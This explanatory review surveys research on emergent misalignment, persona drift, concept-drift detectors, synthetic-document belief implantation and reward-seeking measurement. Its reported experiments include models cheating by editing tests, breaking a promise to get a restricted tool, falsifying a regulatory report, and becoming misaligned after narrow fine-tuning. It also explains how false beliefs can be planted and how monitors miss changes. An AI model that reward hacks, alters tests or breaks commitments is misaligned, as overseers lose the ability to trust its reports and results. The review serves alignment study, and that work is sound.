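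Harmless training moves models along the same axis as harmful training. In the LLaMA and Gemma models, fine-tuning on school mathematics shifted activations in almost exactly the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but less far. A matched test compared models trained on dangerous answers with models trained on safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the safe answers shifted LLaMA's activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones. But across the four models, at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after safe training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training.

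A monitor that used only the main axis missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints in new datasets, while one that used all seven numbers missed 1.8%. Two LLaMA runs reached the same point on the main axis but had misalignment rates of 4.0% and 29.2%, so the smaller movements evidently contain information that the main axis does not. The seven-number monitor usually flagged a problem at the same checkpoint where the behaviour became misaligned, so it gives little advance warning, but it takes fewer resources than repeated behavioural tests.

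Nghiem and colleagues extracted the trait directions once and kept them fixed, so their measurements can't show whether the concepts themselves changed. Different measures are sensitive to different things. Suppose the activations for honest and dishonest answers form two groups, with those for neutral prompts halfway between.

| What training does to the activations | Separation ratio | Cosine with the old direction | Position on the old direction |
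|---|---|---|---|
| Moves all of them equally towards the dishonest side | 1 | 1 | Changes |
| Moves the two groups closer together | Below 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Turns the line between the groups about its midpoint | 1 | Below 1 | Unchanged |

In the first row, the model's representations have all shifted together, but it still distinguishes honest from dishonest answers just as it did before. The other rows describe changes in how it represents the distinction, though even these can leave the concept unchanged if the model's readout changes to match.

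For emergent misalignment, the evidence mostly favours a change of position along existing directions. Wang et al. and Nadaf both reproduced the misbehaviour in models that had never had the harmful training, using directions already in those models. This shouldn't work if fine-tuning had to build a new concept of bad conduct.

But the persona varies with the training data. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, extracted misalignment directions from Qwen models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for the uneven shape of the activation space, the cosines between pairs of these directions were only 0.03 to 0.27. Training on each dataset seems to draw on a largely separate part of what the model has learned about bad characters.

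The fine-tuning method also matters. After training on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt's 32-billion-weight chat model gave 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Measured on one set of texts, LoRA moved the model towards the persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. On a second set, both methods moved it away, full fine-tuning further, so whether a model appears to move towards or away from the persona can depend on the texts used to measure it.

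A more direct test would be to have the misaligned models classify conduct as honest or harmful, and to extract the trait directions again after training. This would show whether the classifications or the directions had changed along with the behaviour.

### Persona drift under different training objectives

Correct and harmless data can also shift a model's character. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives on the same tasks, including school mathematics. They measured persona drift by how often a model's questionnaire answers matched "Dark Triad" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Differences between the objectives emerged only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training.

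| Objective | What the model learns to do | Persona drift with the most training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitate the answers | Largest |
| Direct preference optimisation | Favour the better of two answers | Clear |
| Inoculation prompting | Imitate, with some prompts openly requesting bad behaviour | Close to supervised fine-tuning |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Imitate, given a label such as "safe" | Reduced |
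| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Imitate the better answer and rank it above the worse one | None measurable |
| Penalty on divergence | Imitate while staying close to the original model | None measurable |

Inoculation prompting made models more resistant to jailbreaks but did little to improve their questionnaire answers, so resistance to attack and stability of character are separate properties. A drawback of ORPO was that, with the most training, its model solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

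Surprisingly, Vennemeyer and colleagues found no drift with a divergence penalty weighted at 0.001, whereas Elcock and colleagues still found an average shift of 4.26 points with a larger weight of 0.05. The weights may not be comparable, because one team trained LoRA adapters and the other trained whole models. The questionnaire may also be less sensitive than a set of 15 tests. Vennemeyer and colleagues treat their explanations for the differences between objectives as hypotheses.

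### Testing whether the direction causes the behaviour

A direction and a behaviour could be correlated without one causing the other. Supervised fine-tuning changed both representations and behaviour more than reinforcement learning did, so pooling models from the two methods could produce a strong correlation even if separate parts of the update caused each change.

Steering tests whether a direction can produce the behaviour. It needs a comparison with a random direction of the same length, because any large push can disrupt a model. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used the average shift in activations that fine-tuning had caused on the training questions. Adding this shift to the activations for unrelated questions raised misalignment significantly more than adding a random vector did. Drake and Eberstadt added a persona direction from one model to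 another that shared only its pretraining. About 2.8% of the answers became misaligned, against 1.1% with a random direction, which is a small but real effect.

Successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't show that training worked through that direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining dangerous requests, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't do. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities between them typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, so the steering results alone would make all 11 look like the same mechanism.

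Removing a direction tests whether a behaviour depends on it. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. The misaligned behaviour therefore depended partly, but not entirely, on the persona direction.

Interventions during training come closest to testing what fine-tuning relies on, but their results conflict. Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the intervention may have prevented misalignment by stopping the model from learning from the data at all.

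Drake and Eberstadt instead steered models away from the persona while training all their weights on bad medical advice. This raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight model and from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-weight one, while steering along random directions caused no such increase. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the persona is only part of how a model learns openly harmful advice, so removing it isn't a general remedy. Another possibility is that training changes the weights to counteract the steering, and they continue to push the model towards the persona after the steering stops.

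The behavioural side of these experiments needs controls too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it didn't return when harmful training resumed. However, the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, resuming harmful training could misalign the model again. They also found that sudden turns in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had treated as a sign of emergent misalignment, didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

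## Detecting concept drift when the world or the labels change

In most of the experiments so far, further training changed the model. A model can also become wrong while its weights stay the same, because the correct answers have changed. Researchers in streaming machine learning, who build models that handle cases as they arrive, have studied this since at least the 1990s and call it concept drift.

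"Concept" has a different meaning in that field. It isn't a category inside the system but a fact about the world. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define it as the joint probability of inputs X and correct labels y, which has two parts:

P(X, y) = P(X) · P(y | X)

### Changed inputs and changed answers

In virtual drift, only P(X) changes, so the model gets a different mix of cases but the right answer to each case stays the same. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of a weather model trained in autumn that starts to receive winter data. In real drift, P(y | X) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, a new strain of an illness may change which disease a set of symptoms indicates.

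For a system that detects deception, virtual drift could be a rise in conversations about used cars that brings more true but misleading statements. Real drift could occur if a games site starts to allow bluffing. A bluff with the same text would no longer count as deceptive, and the input doesn't include the rule that changed. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) likewise notes that hidden variables may cause drift. It uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X, y), but real drift matters most for values.

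Drift also varies in speed and pattern. Sudden drift replaces the old rule at once. In gradual drift, some cases follow the old rule and others follow the new one, which becomes more common over time. If the transition lasts 1,000 cases and proceeds evenly, the 250th case has a 25% chance of following the new rule. Incremental drift passes through intermediate rules. In recurring drift, an old rule returns, as seasonal shopping habits do.

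### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which needs only a record of which predictions were wrong. While the world stays the same, a model that keeps learning should make fewer errors, so a significant rise suggests that the correct answers have changed. After i cases, DDM computes the error rate p and its standard deviation:

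s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

It stores p_min and s_min, the values from the point where p + s was lowest, and checks each new p + s against two thresholds:

Warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

Drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes in its first 400 cases, and this is its best point so far. Then p_min is 0.10 and s_min is √(0.10 × 0.90/400) = 0.015, so the warning threshold is 0.130 and the drift threshold is 0.145. If the error rate on new cases jumps to 30%, with the mistakes evenly spread, DDM gives a warning after about 32 more cases and declares drift after about 70. It then trains a new model on only the 38 or so cases since the warning. If the error rate falls back before reaching the drift threshold, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

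A new classifier trained only on the few cases seen since a sudden change may be poor. Žliobaitė and Kuncheva (2010) show in *Theoretical Window Size for Classification in the Presence of Sudden Concept Drift* that the old classifier can still be better just after the change.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data with known changes. In one task, the rule for sorting shapes went from "small and red" to "green or circular" and then to "medium or large". A neural network ended with an error rate of 35.1% without DDM and 0.2% with it. The perceptron, a simpler learner, gained much less from DDM and did slightly worse with it on three of the eight datasets. On real electricity prices from New South Wales, DDM reduced a decision tree's error on the final day from 18.7% to 10.4%. They also tried every starting week for the training data, and none gave a lower error.

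*Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) points out that DDM can become insensitive over long periods because it averages all the errors since the last drift. If the model in the example had run for 10,000 cases instead of 400, with the same 10% error rate, DDM would need about 308 new cases to declare drift.

### ADWIN

ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing") is less affected by a long history. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to choose its own window of recent data. The window usually holds a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct prediction. ADWIN considers different ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. It signals a change if, for any cut, the two averages differ by at least ε:

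|μ₀ − μ₁| ≥ ε, where ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m))

Here n = n₀ + n₁, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and δ sets the risk of a false alarm that the user accepts. ADWIN then drops the oldest results until no cut shows such a difference, so the window grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà also prove limits on how often ADWIN gives false alarms or misses changes.

The table compares the two methods when the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%, with δ = 0.05 and evenly spread mistakes.

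| Cases before the change | New cases until DDM declares drift | New cases until ADWIN signals a change |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 70 | about 204 |
| 10,000 | about 308 | about 174 |

### Responding to drift

The simplest response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data and discard the rest. A less drastic option is to keep older data but give it less weight. An ensemble can give more weight to models that perform well and replace those that don't. For recurring drift, a system can store old models and reuse the one that best fits the current data. A drift alarm can trigger any of these responses, but Khan and Sadaoui also describe passive methods, which update the model continually without trying to detect drift.

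Passive methods, which adapt without first detecting drift, do surprisingly well. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compared 22 methods on 11 real or partly real data streams. On one stream of insect data, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) trained only at the start got 19.3% of cases right, while one retrained regularly on recent cases got 58.4%. Some adaptation was clearly necessary, but the methods often didn't need to detect drift.

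An adaptive forest that uses drift detectors and updates after every case had the best median rank. When Gower-Winter and colleagues made it update only as often as the retrained forests, on every stream at least one retrained forest beat it. Retraining on all past data was best on eight streams and retraining on only recent data was best on three, so discarding old data after a change can also lose useful information.

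They also argue that people usually can't verify an alarm on real data. If an average rises steadily from 0 to 10, comparing the first half of the window with the second gives a difference of only about 5. The result depends on where the detector splits the window. Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that drift occurred either, since retraining on newer data often helps even without drift.

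### Language models and learning one case at a time

In language models, too, the right response depends on the kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests a model on both changed Wikipedia facts and slow, noisy drift. For the drift test, the researchers trained the same model on company reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, to predict whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days.

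The method that pulled the model towards its own earlier answers had damaged unchanged facts in the Wikipedia test, but here it raised accuracy on future years from about 50% before training to about 62%. The reinforcement learning method that had handled changed facts well lowered accuracy on both past and future years, probably because noisy rewards reinforced wrong answers. Feedback about values is often noisy too, so success at updating facts may not carry over to updating values.

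Learning from cases in sequence can also change how a model treats earlier ones. Li and Hiratani (2026), in *Implicit Target Shift in Online Learning*, proved this for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarities between cases. A model that learns case by case ends up where an ordinary learner would if it had all the cases at once but with slightly wrong labels. Each new case shifts the effective label yᵢ of an earlier case i:

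new yᵢ = old yᵢ − η · e · k(x_new, xᵢ)

Here η is the learning rate, e is the model's prediction for the new case minus the correct label, and k measures how similar the two cases are. Suppose the earlier case was a lie told during a card game, labelled 1 for "deceptive". The new case is a permitted bluff labelled 0, and the model predicts 0.8, so e is 0.8. If η is 0.5 and k is 0.6, the lie's effective label falls from 1 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.76, while its recorded label stays at 1.

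Li and Hiratani also worked out how to adjust labels to cancel this effect. The exact adjustment requires knowing all future cases, but an approximate version improved neural networks on two image-classification benchmarks. The proof doesn't cover such networks, so this is only early evidence that the correction would work for language models.

### When the labels are value judgements

DDM and most uses of ADWIN measure how much a model disagrees with a set of labels, so in principle they could detect a change in the model's own concepts as well as a change in the labels. If an update stopped a model from treating true but misleading statements as deceptive, and human reviewers still labelled them deceptive, the model's measured error rate would rise.

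However, reviewers can label only a small share of what a widely used system does. If they check one conversation in 1,000, the 70 cases that DDM needed in the first example would take 70,000 conversations. Labels may also come late or never. According to *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), most adaptive methods assume that labels are available immediately, but *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives each label an arrival time, which can be infinite. With deception, the missing labels are unlikely to be a random sample, because users who don't realize they were deceived won't report it.

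Reviewers also disagree about values. Suppose 20% of their labels are wrong at random. A true error rate of 10% then appears as 26%, and 30% appears as 38%, so a jump of 20 percentage points looks like a jump of 12. With 400 earlier cases, DDM would need about 266 new labels instead of 70. More labels average out random mistakes, but they won't help if the reviewers all overlook the same kind of deception.

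Even a correct alarm doesn't show whether the world or the labels have changed. The usual response is to train the model on the new labels. That makes sense if a game's rules now permit bluffing, but it would damage the model's values if reviewers had become careless. Human standards can also shift for good reasons, and the error rate alone doesn't show whether the new standards are better or worse.

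The detectors fail completely if the system provides its own labels. Suppose an update narrows the system's concept of deception to false statements. The system now classifies misleading but true statements as honest and agrees with those classifications when asked to check them, so it records no errors. A copy from before the update would provide a more independent check, but it would also count improvements as errors, such as learning that bluffing in a game isn't deceptive when the players have agreed to it.

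### Detection without labels

Some detectors don't use labels. The most common approach compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of older ones, using a statistical test or a second classifier trained to tell the two groups apart. Others track the model's predictions. STUDD, for example, trains a "student" model to imitate the deployed one and checks whether the imitation gets worse. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) adapts statistical process control, a technique for monitoring whether a process stays within normal limits.

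In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) introduced known changes into seven real datasets to compare 14 detectors and show what they miss. The table gives the average rank of three detectors after sudden changes, where 1 is the best.

| Detector | What it tracks | Input features shuffled | One class relabelled as another |
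|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors, using labels | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| ABCD(X) | Input features | 1.0 | 13.1 |
| STUDD | How well a student imitates the model | 6.8 | 9.6 |

ABCD(X) was the best detector when the inputs changed and close to the worst when only the correct answers changed. SEED did well on both kinds of change, but the benchmark gave it every label immediately. Krempl and Spiliopoulou's *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams* cites Žliobaitė's result that unlabelled data can reveal a change in P(y | X) only if P(X) changes in a related way, which explains the pattern. The same limit applied to Lamaakal and colleagues' image classifiers when only the meanings of their categories changed.

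*CALM* (2025) proposes using a language model to judge whether a change in a data stream is meaningful, because statistical tests can react to harmless noise. This could help when a change in wording matters more than a change in averages. For values, though, the judge needs a sound concept of its own, because a judge that had been through the same update might classify the narrower idea of deception as normal.

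Tracking a system's outputs is more promising when the system has changed. If it stops treating true but misleading statements as deceptive, the share of statements it flags should fall. But that share would also fall if users changed the subject, and it would stay the same if the system also began flagging an equal number of harmless bluffs.

Running the old and new versions on the same test cases avoids both problems, because each pair of answers comes from the same input. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends regression tests, which repeat earlier checks after a change, partly because a provider's new model can alter a product whose own code has not changed. Reviewers could then focus on the cases where the two versions' answers differ, but they would miss any mistakes that both versions make. The comparison also works only if the test set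 includes cases like the car seller's reply.

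## How a changed factual belief alters what a model does

An update can make a model answer a test case differently just by teaching it a new fact. Someone comparing the old and new versions could easily mistake this for a change in the model's values.

It isn't obvious that language models have beliefs in any useful sense. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the number predicted responses well enough that it is useful to describe these models as having beliefs.

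### Three routes from belief to action

The formula for an agent that maximises utility can be extended to include the categories the agent sorts outcomes into:

score(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · V(c(o))

As before, P represents the agent's beliefs about what action a leads to, c(o) is the category of outcome o, and V is how much the agent favours that category. A language model doesn't store these separately, but a new belief can in effect change any of them.

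If the belief changes P, the system pursues the same value by new means. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The models applied most of these facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. A model that sets the oven to 450°F is still trying to help, but it will burn the cakes.

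If a changed factual belief alters how the system classifies cases, the system applies the same value using the new classification. For example, when the system learned that a card game's rules allow bluffing, it stopped counting bluffs in that game as deceptive.

A new factual belief can change what a system values, or only how it acts on the values it already has. Suppose a system learns that most patients prefer reassurance to accurate bad news, and it starts to give false reassurance. Its values may be unchanged, and it may just believe that this is a better way to help. But if it also misleads a patient who has asked for the truth, it probably gives honesty less weight than it used to.

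Asking the system to label examples of the conduct would help distinguish these cases, and so would telling it that the old fact holds in the situation at hand.

| What the new belief changed | Labels | Behaviour when told that the old fact holds |
|---|---|---|
| The means | Same as before | Returns to the old behaviour |
| The classification | Different | Returns to the old behaviour |
| The value | Same as before | Keeps the new behaviour |

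Neither test is conclusive, since the system's labels may be unreliable and it may not believe what it is told.

A new belief may also have no effect on behaviour. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and used its past moves to estimate how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the model's own belief. This loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The model's actions therefore fit its beliefs better after reasoning, even though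 the probe estimates of its position were less precise. These figures are rough, because the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, with four directions to choose from.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

To study how beliefs affect behaviour, researchers need to change one belief and leave everything else alone. They could state the new fact in the prompt, but the model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) puts the fact into the model's weights instead, in the same way that pretraining does:

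1. Researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background and supporting reasons.
2. A language model breaks the description down into separate facts.
3. It then lists types of document that might mention these facts, such as news articles and textbooks, thinks of ideas for each type, and writes and revises thousands of documents.
4. The researchers put a special tag at the start of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.
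5. They train the model on the mixture by next-word prediction.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each fact. Training on many paraphrases of the original description, rather than on varied documents, produced beliefs that generalised less well.

The precautions in the fourth step can keep a model from using an implanted fact. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, often found that a model could state the fact when asked but didn't use it in a task. They got better results by leaving out the tag and sometimes the web pages, and by writing documents about situations similar to the task. These changes caused some loss of general ability, and 2 to 10% of the responses from one model, gpt-oss-120b, ended in gibberish.

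SDF can also change more than the intended belief. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, a model with 3 billion weights updated related beliefs as expected but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-weight model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always update the related ones. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), narrow training of this kind shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, enough to reveal the subject of the training. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removes this trace, so a model trained without that text may be a poor stand-in for one that learned the same fact in the usual way.

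Training documents meant to isolate the effect of a belief about the world should not describe how AI models behave. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents which merely discuss Claude's tendency to exploit its reward can raise or lower that tendency.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted belief

A model may repeat a claim without believing it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It has three parts:

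- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning where it matters only indirectly. For the cake claim, they asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries and for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the belief survives scrutiny. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.
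- Internal similarity is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts, spanning four grades of plausibility, in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, on a smaller model, of whether a strict probe could distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | Did the strict probe detect the falsehoods? |
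|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | It missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Yes |

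Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) worked well for all but the egregious claims. The models used the implanted facts in practical tasks and defended them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the beliefs, at least up to about 1,200 tokens.

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. The prompted models also applied the facts in practical tasks, but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact, such as cakes to a baking temperature. It often implanted one detail or consequence without the rest, and performed poorly on most tests.

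An ordinary truth probe, fitted on general knowledge, classified most of the facts implanted by prompting or SDF as true and the facts they replaced as false. So a probe could suggest that a prompted model's belief had changed even if a few turns of argument would reverse the change. The strict probe could instead understate belief, because telling implanted facts from real ones doesn't show that the model disbelieves the implanted ones. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

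The egregious beliefs were brittle. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly said the law was wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is probably because so much of the model's earlier training contradicts such a claim. An obscure news event appears in few documents and has few consequences, whereas the real law of gravity underlies countless textbooks, worked problems and calculations of orbits. Tens of millions of tokens of new text can't revise all of that, so the model can still reject the false law when asked about it.

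All of these are beliefs about facts. Slocum and colleagues note that safety work may need to implant larger systems of belief or moral views, which they didn't test.

### Honesty as a value or as a way to score well

In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from an automated grader. One model might keep its promises because it values honesty, and another because it believes the grader rewards honesty. The two models behave identically as long as the grader does reward honesty.

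In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs. It differs from reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A model can learn one such exploit without generally acting on its beliefs about what graders reward.

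Højmark and colleagues first taught a model that one authority had a certain preference, then checked whether the model adopted it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents about a fictional European Union law that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey EU law, and wrote list comprehensions. The model was still pleasing the leadership, but in a new way, which the researchers call belief transfer. Because of belief transfer, models changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the experiment couldn't show which authority they followed.

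The solution was to give two authorities opposite preferences, and to train a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. Let f be a behaviour such as using list comprehensions and ¬f the alternative. The gap between the copies is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is how often a copy does f, G is the grader and D is the other authority, such as users or the leadership. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues usually replace R with its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate that is already near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

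Several features of this design help isolate the belief's effect. Each copy trains on about 4,600 documents per authority, with matched token counts and similar formats. If such documents make a model more careful or more forgetful regardless of who prefers what, both copies change equally and the gap stays the same. Belief transfer can't explain a positive gap, because the other authority explicitly wants the opposite. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer, so they give the model no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

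Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The original model had favoured the grader, and training had moved it towards users without fully reversing that preference.

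### A promise kept or broken

The main results come from checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how often the released o3 would break a promise.

In one test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a coding task. To get the administrator rights that unlock the tool, it has to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It must then either break the promise or fail the task.

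One copy of each checkpoint, the "completion copy", learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other, the "honesty copy", learned the reverse. The last column of the table below gives the gap in log-odds.

| Checkpoint | Completion copy broke its promise | Honesty copy broke its promise | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
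| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

In one transcript from the late completion copy, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word, then made the promise and broke it. In a second test, the model could falsify a regulatory report, and the gap was again small early in training and large later.

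Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the checkpoint had before SDF. This may seem odd, since one of them had learned that the grader rewards breaking promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents, whichever preference they assign to the grader, make honesty more salient. A simple model shows how this could work. Let b be the log-odds of breaking the promise before SDF, c the reduction from reading so much about honesty, g the influence of the grader's preference and d that of the leadership's. Then

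completion copy: b − c + (g − d)

honesty copy: b − c − (g − d)

If c is larger than g − d, both copies fall below b. Subtracting one line from the other removes b and c and leaves 2(g − d). In the late checkpoint, the completion copy stayed close to its original rate, so g − d was apparently large enough to cancel c.

The simple model also shows a limit of the method. The gap measures the grader's influence relative to the leadership's, so a small gap could mean that the early checkpoint ignored both or followed both about equally.

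Højmark and colleagues therefore compared more pairs of authorities, using three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints and tested them on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew during training, while the gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less. But on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the grader's lead over users probably shrank.

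A similar test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning until they cheated by editing the tests meant to check their code. On short Python tasks, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, but Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have strengthened a general tendency to follow the grader as well as teaching a particular trick. However, the gpt-oss-120b figures come from a single stylistic choice, between list comprehensions and loops.

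### Other explanations for the growing gap

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the average gap grew because the late o3 checkpoint was better at remembering the documents. When asked directly, all the checkpoints recalled them about equally well, but the late one mentioned them more often while reasoning about a task. The gap still grew when they included only responses that correctly recalled an authority's preference, though this left very few responses from the early checkpoint. It also grew when they compared responses of similar length.

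These checks concern coding style, so the honesty results could still be partly due to the late checkpoint recalling the documents more often, although failing to recall them wouldn't alone explain why it sided with the grader.

The evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and each reported rate was measured on a single fine-tuned copy. In an earlier check on a smaller model, five copies trained on overlapping samples of documents differed by at most six points, which is small compared with a 78-point gap.

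The method also depends on the model's concepts. A document about "the grader" changes the intended belief only if the model connects that phrase with whatever it represents as the source of its reward. Højmark and colleagues think capable models probably do, because the grader is so important in their training. But they acknowledge that enough reinforcement learning could give a model concepts that ordinary documents can't easily describe. A small gap might then mean only that the documents didn't change the intended belief.

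### What happens when someone corrects the belief

The late honesty copy kept its promise 91% of the time, but the completion copy, which started from the same weights, did so only 13% of the time. The honesty copy's good behaviour therefore depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, though someone who saw only that copy might conclude that it valued honesty. If it learned that the grader actually rewards finishing the task, its honesty would probably disappear without any change in its values, because honesty had apparently been a means of satisfying the grader.

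This is an inference from two copies, since Højmark and colleagues didn't correct the belief in one copy and test it again. It also doesn't show that all honest behaviour in language models depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. A model that valued honesty for its own sake should keep its promises under both beliefs, and some models may. Developers should therefore test a model's good behaviour under different beliefs about what the grader rewards before relying on it.

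The same reasoning suggests that developers could remove bad behaviour by correcting the belief behind it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested a version of this idea. Learning to exploit graders can cause emergent misalignment, but inoculation prompting, which in this case tells the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable, largely prevents it. Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect in advance with SDF. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws, then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which taught the model to cheat.

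The documents were meant to reclassify reward hacking as acceptable without changing the model's values. Before the reinforcement learning, they seemed to have worked, since the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of examples of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been given the documents. Its misalignment scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The model's stated classification had changed, but the link between cheating and other bad behaviour evidently hadn't weakened. Asking a model to label cases can therefore mislead researchers about how it will generalise from later training.

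In a second experiment, the documents said that models which exploit graders tend to judge ethical questions by consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it gave reasons based on consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. This result is closer to a change in what the model values, because the documents contained no new facts about the dilemmas. Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can create a new association more easily than it can break an old one. They tested only one model and one training environment, and acknowledge that larger or more specific sets of documents might work better.

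Correcting a belief can go wrong even earlier, when the developer chooses the training documents. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false can make them believe the claim. A developer who fine-tunes a model on thousands of documents denying that graders reward broken promises could teach it that graders do reward them.

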